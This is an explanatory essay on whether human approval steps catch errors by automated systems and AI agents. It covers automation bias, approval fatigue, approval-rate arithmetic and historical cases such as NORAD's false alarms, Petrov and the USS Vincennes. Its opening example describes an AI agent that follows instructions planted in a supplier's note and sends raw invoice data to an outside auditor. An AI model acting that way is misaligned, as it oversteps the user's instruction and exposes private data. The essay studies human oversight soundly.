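# Do Human Approval Steps Catch the Errors of Automated Agents?

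## What an approval step is and how to measure whether it works

An approval step is a point at which an automated system must wait for a person to allow or refuse an action it proposes. Suppose a user tells an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with other software) to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to the outside auditor. Later, the user gets a request to approve sending a file named report.csv to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient, the agent has permission to send files, and the file name is unremarkable, so the user approves. But the file contains the raw invoice rows, because several steps earlier the agent followed instructions aimed at it in a supplier's note.

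*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and reports a test of the same kind of requests on volunteers. Twenty of the volunteers saw an ordinary approval prompt with a short description of the action. They approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests and 91.7% of the safe ones.

Lawmakers rely on people in this position. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) reports mixed evidence that such oversight works: operators have overlooked machines' errors in some settings and caught them in others, and they have sometimes overruled a machine that was right.

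### Consent, veto and review afterwards

Engineers usually place approval steps on a ten-level scale of automation. *Flight to the Future* (1997), a National Research Council study of air traffic control, takes the scale from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level one the computer gives no help, and at level ten it ignores the human. Between these extremes, at level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level six it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before going ahead. At level seven it acts first and informs the person afterwards, so the person can only review finished work.

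In practice, these levels differ in what happens if the person does nothing. At level five the action waits, at level six it goes ahead, and at level seven it has already happened. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, call level five "management by consent" and level six "management by exception". The American Patriot missile system has a mode for each, and in the management-by-exception mode its operators have about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision.

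Reviewing an action afterwards can prevent harm only if someone can still undo it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposed standard for describing AI agents in banks, grades actions by how reversible they are. It rates a draft memo as fully reversible, a message to a customer as hard to take back, and a wire transfer as irreversible.

The same proposal points out that a software setting requiring approval does not show that anyone is really reviewing, which is also true well outside banking. It counts a deployment as human-approved only if the log shows reviewers taking time over requests, sometimes editing them and sometimes rejecting them. If the log shows reviewers accepting requests reflexively, the deployment drops into the next category, where the agent handles the whole task and a person steps in only on request.

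### The ways in which reviewers fail

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It can lead to commission errors, in which a person follows wrong automated advice although other evidence contradicts it, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automation did not report it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a British case that fits the definition of a commission error. There, 736 people who ran local post offices faced wrongful prosecution because of a faulty accounting system, whose users accepted its figures despite substantial evidence against them. For omission errors, the paper gives the example of a fatal 2016 crash in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky and the driver did not step in.

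Complacency means checking an automated system less when it has usually been right. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the person's attention. It affected both experts and novices, and simple practice did not remove it. The review also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

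Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention to requests as they answer more of them. The AI company Anthropic uses the term for what happened with its programming agent, Claude Code, which by default needed approval before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, people had to click a lot and stopped paying close attention to what they approved. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical safety filters, one that sends a reviewer five requests a day and one that sends five hundred. The reviewer with five requests reads each of them. The reviewer with five hundred is tired and used to approving by the three-hundredth harmless request, so a malicious action late in the day may get through, even though the filter that sends more requests looks safer.

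Fatigue and complacency are easy to confuse because both lead reviewers to approve requests carelessly. Reviewers become complacent when the machine has a good record, but fatigue comes from the number of requests, so it can occur even when the machine's record is poor.

### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants with some examples from aircraft cockpits, gives the classic account of why the reviewer may be badly placed to help. Designers automate whatever they can and leave a person to do the rest, which is mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Both jobs need skills that people acquire and keep by doing the work that has been automated.

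Bainbridge describes how operators who only monitor an automated process become less able to take it over. Physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, but someone who has only watched for a long time may make it swing above and below its target. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. An operator who must suddenly intervene also lacks a current picture of what the plant is doing. Operators of manual plants built up this picture by coming into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over. Something has probably gone wrong when an operator has to intervene, so the job calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would lack.

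Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

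Checking the decisions themselves is the hardest problem, and Bainbridge calls it "an impossible task". If a computer has the job because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, a person cannot check its decisions by remaking them in real time. The person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the designers chose the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear how reliable that check is.

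Not all of this applies to approval steps. The half-hour limit concerns rare events on a quiet display, while an approval request interrupts the person and names the action. The person therefore doesn't have to notice that there is something to decide, but may still lack the skill or background to decide well. Bainbridge also thought that people could be impressive problem solvers when they were not under time pressure. She knew of a plant where the operators switched to manual control on night shifts unless management was present, so people don't always trust automation too much.

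Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the argument to AI agents in a position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They claim that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires. For AI agents in particular, the paper relies on early studies and users' own reports. The mechanism is plausible, but the size of the effect is still uncertain.

### What a reviewer needs in order to catch an error

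To stop a wrong action, a reviewer needs time to examine it, evidence that does not depend on the machine's own account, the skill to judge that evidence, the authority to refuse, and a reason to look. Sterz and colleagues reach a similar list by philosophical argument, holding that an overseer must have causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control (including the ability to stay attentive), and intentions that fit the role.

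In the invoice example, the user has authority and probably skill but lacks evidence, because the request doesn't show where the contents of report.csv came from. A Patriot operator with 15 seconds is short of time. Mitchell and colleagues mention experienced programmers who supervise an agent working in a programming language they don't know, which is a gap in skill. Sterz and colleagues warn of options that exist only in appearance, such as a stop button that doesn't work, which leave the supervisor without authority.

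Reviewers need a reason to examine the output, which is easy to overlook because their job description seems to provide one. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a reviewer should not benefit when the output is approved, and that employers should drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. Most users of AI agents don't meet the first condition, because they want the task they are reviewing to be finished.

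The list also matters for blame, because Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they have enough power, knowledge and self-control. A signature from someone who had no means of seeing the error therefore lets an organisation attach a name to the decision but adds very little safety.

### Why the approval rate reveals so little

Software can easily record the approval rate, the share of all proposals that people approve. Its relation to the quality of the review depends on three other quantities. The base rate, b, is the share of all proposals that are wrong or dangerous. The catch rate, c, is the share of those wrong proposals that the reviewer stops. The false veto rate, f, is the share of sound proposals that the reviewer stops. The approval rate, A, is then

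A = (1 − b)(1 − f) + b(1 − c)

The first term counts sound proposals that the reviewer approves, and the second counts wrong ones. For example, suppose two reviewers each receive the same 10,000 proposals, with a base rate of 1%, so that 100 are wrong.

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (c) | 90% | 10% |
| False veto rate (f) | 2% | 3% |
| Sound proposals approved, of 9,900 | 9,702 | 9,603 |
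| Wrong proposals approved, of 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Approval rate (A) | 97.1% | 96.9% |

The careless reviewer approves slightly less often but lets through nine times as many errors. Because only 1% of proposals are wrong, going from catching none of them to catching all of them would change the approval rate by only one percentage point. The approval rate therefore depends almost entirely on how often reviewers approve sound proposals. Solving the formula for the catch rate gives c = (1 − A − (1 − b)f)/b, and at a base rate of 1%, misestimating f by one percentage point shifts the calculated catch rate by 99 points.

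A high approval rate shows that a reviewer is missing errors only when errors are more common than refusals. If 10% of proposals are wrong and a reviewer approves 97% of all proposals, the reviewer cannot have caught more than 30% of the errors. That conclusion requires some idea of the share of proposals that are wrong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) treats a 97% approval rate as a sign of reflexive clicking, but either reviewer in the table would produce that rate. The company has much stronger evidence from a test in which 143 of 1,053 testers refused planted dangerous commands.

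### Planted errors and audits

Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which proposals were wrong. One way to know is to plant errors among the real proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests periodically adding incorrect but harmless proposals and intercepting them so that an approval has no effect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted error could be given a break, a different task or retraining. Both works also list indirect signs of weak review, such as approval times that shrink while the approval rate stays the same. These signs are useful warnings, but a quick approval may only mean that the request was easy.

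A proper test also measures the false veto rate, since a reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. But they often didn't act on the errors they noticed. They revised their own ratings in 21% of the instances with a planted error, only slightly more than the 17% for correct outputs. A test of an approval step should therefore count refusals, because a reviewer can doubt an action and still approve it.

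Planted errors can give misleading results if they are too obvious or too frequent. Half of the requests in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues were unsafe, and people who meet an error in every second request have far more reason to look than people who meet one in every hundred. Bainbridge also warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. These are reasons to plant few errors, but doing so makes measurement slow. Even with 100 planted errors, the measured catch rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way when the true rate is near one half.

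The alternative is a later audit, in which someone with more time and better evidence re-examines a sample of past decisions. The sample has to include refusals as well as approvals, because an auditor who sees only the errors the reviewer missed cannot tell what share of all errors they make up. When errors are rare, the sample also has to be large. In 1,000 randomly chosen approvals, an auditor would expect to find about one wrong proposal if the careful reviewer in the table had approved them, and about nine if the careless reviewer had.

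The share of all proposals that are wrong and still approved is b(1 − c), or 0.1% for the careful reviewer and 0.9% for the careless one. Improving the machine can therefore reduce this share as much as improving the reviewer. If the base rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, the share for the careless reviewer would be 0.09%, slightly lower than the careful reviewer's share with the original machine. This assumes that the catch rate stays the same when the machine improves, but it may fall if reviewers become complacent. It may also fall if reviewers tire as the number of requests rises, so a catch rate measured on one stream of proposals may not hold for another.

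## The missile warnings of 1979–1983: people who stopped a machine's error

Several times between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet computers reported nuclear attacks that were not happening, and the people on duty judged the reports false. These are the most famous cases of people stopping an automated system's error. Declassified memos and official investigations cover the American ones.

The American warnings came from NORAD, a joint US–Canadian command that collected satellite and radar data at its centre inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated the system, describes how it worked. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine, and radars then tracked the missile. NORAD's computers analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts: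 the command centre in the Pentagon, a backup site, and the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers. The satellites and one type of radar also sent their data straight to all four posts, so officers could compare the computers' conclusion with the sensor readings. An intercontinental missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one launched from a submarine could take less.

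When data looked threatening or ambiguous, duty officers at the four posts held a "missile display conference". If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, more senior people joined a "threat assessment conference". The last stage, a "missile attack conference", would have included the President, but nobody had ever convened one.

### November 1979: a test scenario on the live display

On 9 November 1979 a simulated mass attack appeared on NORAD's live display and on screens at SAC and the Pentagon. Early press reports blamed a training tape loaded by mistake. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the scenario came from software testing NORAD's computers, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

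Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the response in a memo to President Jimmy Carter, which survives with a covering note by a White House military aide, Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that something was wrong, because NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine missiles but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. The threat assessment conference judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the interval as eight minutes.

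Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, describes a display with all the signs of a full-scale strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The officers could not have dismissed such an attack as implausible, and only the sensor data showed that it was not real.

Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the President would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Accounts differ on what the nuclear forces did. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher state of alert. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reports that missile crews received the warning and strapped themselves into their chairs, which could have happened without a formal change of alert. Kimball (2019) contradicts Brown, stating that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown had better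 access to the records, but he also had a reason to reassure the President.

Brown also told Carter that new rules on test computers had made a repeat impossible. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that four months later, test data entered the warning system as real data on two consecutive days. On the second day, an operator in Australia had put a switch in the wrong position. Although the new rules hadn't prevented the error, they had given people a reason to suspect one. All the participants had received 72 hours' notice of the test and were sharing an open voice line, so they recognised the error immediately.

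### June 1980: a failed chip

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. The error first appeared on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), but nobody put any forces on alert.

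At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and soon 200. SAC's staff phoned NORAD, where nobody could see any launches because NORAD's display received its data by a different route. Within two minutes SAC had nevertheless ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared and then showed intercontinental missiles. Twelve minutes after the first false reading, the Pentagon's screen also began to show 200 missiles. The threat assessment conference ended 32 minutes after the first reading, though the officers had reached their conclusion much earlier.

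The error returned on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. This time SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the backup site's showed 2,020.

Hart and Goldwater report that the officers disbelieved the displays because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the sequence expected of an attack, and different command posts were shown different things. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that the right people had recognised the false indication within two to three minutes. The sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so officers didn't have to search for them.

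Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, reportedly received the same kind of warning without those boards. In a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive, the former official Robert Gates recounts that an aide woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski believed the President would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and was convinced the United States had to hit back. One minute before he planned to call Carter, the aide phoned again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The story is second-hand, and its date is disputed. The National Security Archive places the call in November 1979, and Kimball places it in June 1980. If the story is accurate, Brzezinski believed the warning because he had only the number his aide gave him over the telephone.

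### September 1983: Stanislav Petrov

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from Soviet satellites. The system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov recalled in an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the computer rated the reliability of the alert as "highest".

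Soviet ground radars could give the country's leaders up to about 15 minutes' warning of an attack. The satellites, which had joined the warning system only that year, were meant to extend this to perhaps 30. Forden and colleagues think high clouds over a missile field in Montana reflected sunlight into a satellite's sensors. They call this a guess, but the next year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same fields from a different angle, which fits their explanation.

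Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm and later gave several reasons. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. According to RFE/RL, he did not entirely trust the new system. He told the BBC that the alert seemed suspiciously clear, because it had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks and he doubted a real target could have done so under the circumstances. Operators watching by other means told him they had registered no missiles.

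The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds. Soviet radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon. If the satellites gave 30 minutes' warning and the radars 15, the radars would have shown nothing for the first 15 minutes of a real attack. Petrov therefore had to decide mostly based on the odd pattern and his distrust of the system. He put the odds at 50-50, and was sure only when 23 minutes had passed and nothing had happened.

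These reasons, the odds and the wait all come from Petrov, who kept silent about the night for ten years. He also said he believed that any other officer on that shift would have raised the alarm. Accounts differ on what he did. The BBC reports that he phoned army headquarters to report a malfunction, while Forden and colleagues write that he took no action. In Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), the researcher Pavel Podvig cites separate evidence for the false alarm, a semi-official Russian history that mentions it but dates it to July. The history also describes a "stern conversation" between the defence minister and the system's chief designer. Podvig sees no reason to doubt Petrov's account of the night.

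Podvig disputes that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he told Korducki (2025) in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*. The computer sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three levels above Petrov would have assessed it. Soviet forces planned to retaliate only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil, so the leadership would at most have responded to a satellite warning by issuing a preliminary command that made a later launch possible.

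Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, thought the danger was much greater, because the Soviet leadership that autumn expected an attack and was ready to retaliate very quickly. Podvig's argument is more detailed, but it describes the planned procedure, which frightened leaders might not have followed. Whoever is right, Petrov's bunker was not strictly an approval step, because the alarm did not depend on his consent and his superiors were free to ignore his judgement.

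### What made the errors possible to stop

In all the American cases, officers had a second source of evidence that had not passed through the faulty computer. More screens would not have been enough, because in November 1979 three command posts displayed the same false attack.

In June 1980 and in 1983, an implausible attack pattern helped people recognize the warning as false, but the November 1979 warning had no such pattern. Implausibility is also a risky reason to dismiss a warning, since an enemy could attack in an unexpected way. Petrov had reason to doubt the system because he knew it was immature, and the staff in March 1980 had a similar reason because they knew a test was under way. Both would have had less reason to question a mature system with a clean record.

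These conditions affect whether people recognise an error. If they don't, or are still unsure when time runs out, the outcome depends on the default. On 3 and 6 June 1980, SAC's duty officer had standing instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack. The bomber crews started their engines both times, even though officers doubted the warning from the beginning. Sending the bombers to attack would have required many further decisions by senior military and civilian leaders, and nobody made them. The false data therefore triggered the automatic alert but not an attack, which needed consent. SAC later changed the instruction so that, under most conditions, the duty officer had to compare NORAD's warning with the sensors' data before alerting the bombers.

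Hart and Goldwater defend the engine starts as prudent, because bombers have only minutes to escape an attack and crews can shut the engines down again. They conclude that the United States was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war. However, GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, states that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis". Both could be true, because a step that one side can reverse may still alarm the other. When journalists asked whether Soviet officers who saw an American alert might respond with one of their own, a US defence official would not rule it out.

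Not acting is also a safe default only when waiting would not do serious harm. Soviet planners could wait for explosions because they expected some of their missiles and submarines to survive a first strike. The National Security Archive reports Blair's view that American safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when war plans added an option to launch missiles while under attack. That option pressures leaders to decide before the evidence is complete.

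### Why these cases give no catch rate

People remember these warnings because the officers were right. If the last safeguard had failed, few people might have survived to study the failure. Other military crews did make fatal mistakes with automated systems, including the crew of the USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot missile crews in 2003. The famous successes alone show that people can stop a machine's error, but not how often they do.

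Two less famous warnings came in October 1979 and March 1980. On 3 October 1979, one of three West Coast radars indicated with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon (Odom, 1979, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*). The object was an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. In March 1980, the possible path of a real Soviet test missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East (Odom, 1980, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*).

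Hart and Goldwater also give a rough measure of how many warnings officers had to judge. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 missile display conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, none of which led to a missile attack conference. Even if each had been an equally hard and independent test, 147 successes in a row would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as about 2%, or about two failures a year at the pace of those 18 months. The tests were not equally hard, since a missile landing in Kamchatka shows without any human judgment that it was no threat to North America.

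The circumstances were also fairly favourable. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officials might have reacted more drastically if a false warning had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Brown nevertheless assured Carter that human safeguards would catch all false alerts, which goes well beyond what a few successes can support.

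Every warning of an attack in this period was false, so the record cannot show what share of real attacks the officers would have dismissed (the false veto rate). In the Department of Defense memo, Brown wanted to make sure that repeated false alarms did not cause officers to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater noted "an air of confusion" after the officers had identified the data as false on 3 June, and asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data.

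## USS Vincennes, 1988: a crew that misread correct data

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew thought they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter that was diving towards them. The ship's computers had tracked the airliner correctly, but the crew misreported what it was and what it was doing. In the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980, by contrast, the computer display was faulty and officers used reliable sensor data to reject it.

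Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, which had access to the ship's data tapes. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains Fogarty's report and endorsements by General George Crist, who headed US forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The three officers agreed on the outline of events but disagreed about which errors mattered.

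### From take-off to launch

Iran and Iraq were at war, and the US Navy was escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf. A year earlier, the frigate USS Stark had held its fire as an Iraqi aircraft approached. The aircraft attacked the ship by mistake, killing some of the crew. The Navy afterwards reminded its captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Intelligence reports warned of an Iranian attack around 4 July, and Iran had just moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners and military aircraft shared.

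On the morning of 3 July an Iranian gunboat fired at or near a helicopter from the Vincennes. The cruiser and a frigate headed for the Iranian boats at high speed, and both opened fire at 9:43 by the cruiser's clock. Flight 655 took off four minutes later, during the fight. The distances and altitudes below are the ones the cruiser's computers recorded.

| Ship's time | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude (feet) | Event |
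|---|---|---|---|
| 9:47 | 47 | 900 | Radar detects the aircraft, and an operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 9:50 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a military transponder code and a possible F-14 |
| 9:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The task force commander agrees that the ship may fire |
| 9:52 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds fire |
| 9:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Reports of a descent begin soon afterwards |
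| 9:54:05 | about 12 | about 12,400 | The captain turns the firing key |
| 9:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

Captain Will Rogers learned of a possible air threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before deciding to fire, and focused on the gunboats for most of that time. At about 9:50 a shell jammed in the forward gun, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring its other gun to bear. The turn threw books and loose equipment to the floor of the combat information center, the dark room where Rogers and the crew were running the fight.

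Rogers had a reason not to wait much longer. The aircraft was covering about six miles a minute. Iran had air-launched missiles with a range of up to 13 nautical miles, and the cruiser's missiles were less likely to hit a target closer than 10. Rogers had announced that the ship would fire at 20 miles, but he held off for more than a minute because nobody had detected the radar signals that an F-14 would normally emit.

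### How the airliner became an F-14

Aegis, the cruiser's air-defence system, could track many aircraft at once but could not recognise their type. The crew identified aircraft partly by their transponders, which answer a radio query with a code. Civilian and military aircraft both answer on a channel called Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II, so a Mode II answer is good evidence of a military aircraft. Flight 655 answered on Mode III, with the code 6760, from take-off until the missiles hit. This did not prove it was an airliner, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III.

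At about 9:50 the identification operator reported a Mode II answer with the code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty concluded that the answer had come from an aircraft other than Flight 655. The operator's device picked up answers only from a zone that the operator had to move by hand. The operator set it over Bandar Abbas as Flight 655 took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. The weather was carrying radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. The main Aegis computer, which matched each answer to a particular aircraft, never recorded a Mode II code for Flight 655.

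The crew also had a list of airline flights, which the same operator checked when the aircraft first appeared. Flight 655 was listed for Sundays, and 3 July was a Sunday, but the operator did not find it. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018) attributes this partly to the dark room, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure. The list gave the departure as 9:50 Iranian time, which was 9:20 by the ship's clock, and the airliner left 27 minutes late.

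The traffic at Bandar Abbas made an airliner quite likely. Civilian flights were due to leave at six different times that Sunday, while F-14s had flown one patrol a day over the previous eight days. But of the 150 challenges American ships had issued in the preceding month, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial ones, so a crew judging from experience would have expected a military aircraft.

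The identification spread quickly. The operator announced it over the crew's voice circuits, and another crew member typed "F-14" beside the aircraft's symbol on a large shared screen. Several people thought the ship's signals-intelligence team had also reported an F-14, so they believed that two sources agreed. Fogarty considered it probable that the team had made such a report, but the team denied it.

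The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed on information about aircraft, was among those who heard the report. The coordinator queried the transponder again and got only a Mode III answer, but kept reporting an F-14. At about 9:51 an officer behind Rogers saw that the aircraft was slowly climbing, jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning, but the identification did not change.

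### A climb reported as a dive

Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator began reporting that it was descending, and repeated this whenever the voice circuit was free, eventually shouting. Three other crew members supported the report, though perhaps not independently. At the time, the airliner was climbing through about 12,000 feet at 380 knots.

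The displays made this mistake easier to make and harder to notice. Four large screens showed each aircraft's position, course, speed and label, but not its altitude. Altitude appeared only as a number on a small readout at each console, so an operator had to compare successive numbers to tell a climb from a dive. The screens also drew the 20-mile-wide airway as a single line. Rogers thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles from the centre of the airway, although it was well inside.

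Rogers did not normally use the readout because he believed the operators were better trained to read it. The officer who advised him on air threats had a readout directly in front of him, and according to Crist, a quick look would have shown the altitude rising. The officer passed on the report of a dive without checking it and later told the inquiry, "I had no reason to doubt them."

Fogarty asked two Navy medical specialists, a psychiatrist and a physiologist, why the crew's memories differed so much from the tapes. They proposed "scenario fulfilment", in which a person convinced that an expected event is happening unconsciously distorts or rejects information that does not fit. On this account, the coordinator was sure that an F-14 was attacking and so perceived the dive that an attacker might make. The reports of a dive came after the F-14 identification, which is consistent with this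 explanation. However, the specialists arrived after the hearings had closed and could not test their explanation against the possibility of a simpler mistake.

Fogarty suggested two simpler mistakes. The coordinator may have called out only the distance, which was falling, and listeners may have taken it for the altitude. Or the coordinator may have confused the two numbers on the readout. Some memories may also have come from after the launch. Several crew members remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which Fogarty matched to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missiles struck, as it fell towards the sea.

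Rogers blamed a reused track number. Aegis had first labelled the airliner 4474, then switched to 4131, a number from the frigate USS Sides. A few minutes later, 4474 reappeared on the Vincennes, now assigned to a US Navy jet more than 100 miles away. According to Cox, Rogers asked about 4474 and was told, correctly, that it was descending at 450 knots.

Fogarty concluded that no such mix-up had occurred, because two aircraft had not held the same number at the same time. But an operator could still have looked up the old number. The timeline in the U.S. Department of Defense report shows that someone on the Vincennes selected 4474 for five seconds at about 9:52, when it belonged to the distant jet. The jet's speed was 448 knots, close to the false speed of about 445 that some of the crew remembered for the airliner. In the master's thesis *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*,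 Dotterway (1992) statistically compared the crew's memories with the recorded data. Dotterway sided with Rogers and gave stress less weight than Fogarty had.

The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* objects that Rogers had announced the plan to fire before the second track numbered 4474 appeared. This is good evidence that the track number did not prompt the original plan. But Rogers then held fire at 20 miles, so a false report of a dive could still have affected the final decision. If the mix-up did occur, the system's reuse of track numbers is partly to blame, and scenario fulfilment explains less of the error.

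### The unanswered warnings and the USS Sides

Rogers also took the aircraft's silence as a sign that it was hostile. Accounts put the number of radio warnings between nine and twelve. By both Fogarty's count and Cox's, more than half were on a military distress frequency, although the Navy had told its ships that commercial aircraft would not answer there. The rest were on a civilian distress frequency, which Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to because he was busy with the climb and in contact with air traffic controllers. The Vincennes had only one radio that could reach those controllers, and changing its preset frequencies could take more than an hour.

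Most of the warnings identified the aircraft by its course and speed and omitted its transponder code. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Navy later reported that only one warning, which the Sides sent 40 seconds before the launch, was clearly meant for this aircraft. An airliner would probably not have answered either, so the aircraft's silence was weak evidence of an attack.

The Sides was about 18 miles away and received nearly the same information over a data link. Its captain, David Carlson, had heard that the aircraft was an F-14 and ordered his crew to point a missile-guidance radar at it. The aircraft flew on, whereas Iranian military aircraft usually turned back when they detected such a beam. Airliners do not normally carry equipment to detect one. Carlson saw that the aircraft was climbing, flying slowly and giving off no radar signals. He also knew of no case in which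 an F-14 had attacked a ship, and he judged that it was not a threat.

Some of Carlson's crew recognised the code as an airliner's. Two said they had told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember being told. Carlson learned of their identification only after the airliner had been shot down, so the correct information did not reach the captain in time on the Sides either.

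The aircraft was easier to judge correctly from the Sides, which was not in a gunfight or in the aircraft's path. Even so, Carlson did not object when he heard that Rogers meant to fire. He recalled thinking that the captain of an Aegis cruiser with an intelligence team aboard "must know something I don't know". The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* reports that Carlson later regretted not pushing for another check of the transponder.

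### The dispute over blame

Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, and wrote that Rogers might not have fired if it had been his only source of information. He thought stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role in the errors. He judged that Rogers had acted prudently on the information available. His panel recommended a letter of censure for Rogers's adviser on air threats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci withdrew the letter, according to the newspaper's *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, and nobody was disciplined.

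Crowe argued that the errors had not been critical. Under standing orders, crews labelled every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so Rogers would have had to treat this one as a possible attacker even if nobody had called it an F-14. The reports of a dive began only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, and an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. But Crist thought the final report of a dive "may have been pivotal".

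Crist's view seems more likely, because Rogers had already held fire once when evidence was missing. Crowe's argument is also a poor defence of the procedure. If correct information about the aircraft's identity and altitude would not have prevented the launch, requiring the captain's consent gave an airliner very little protection.

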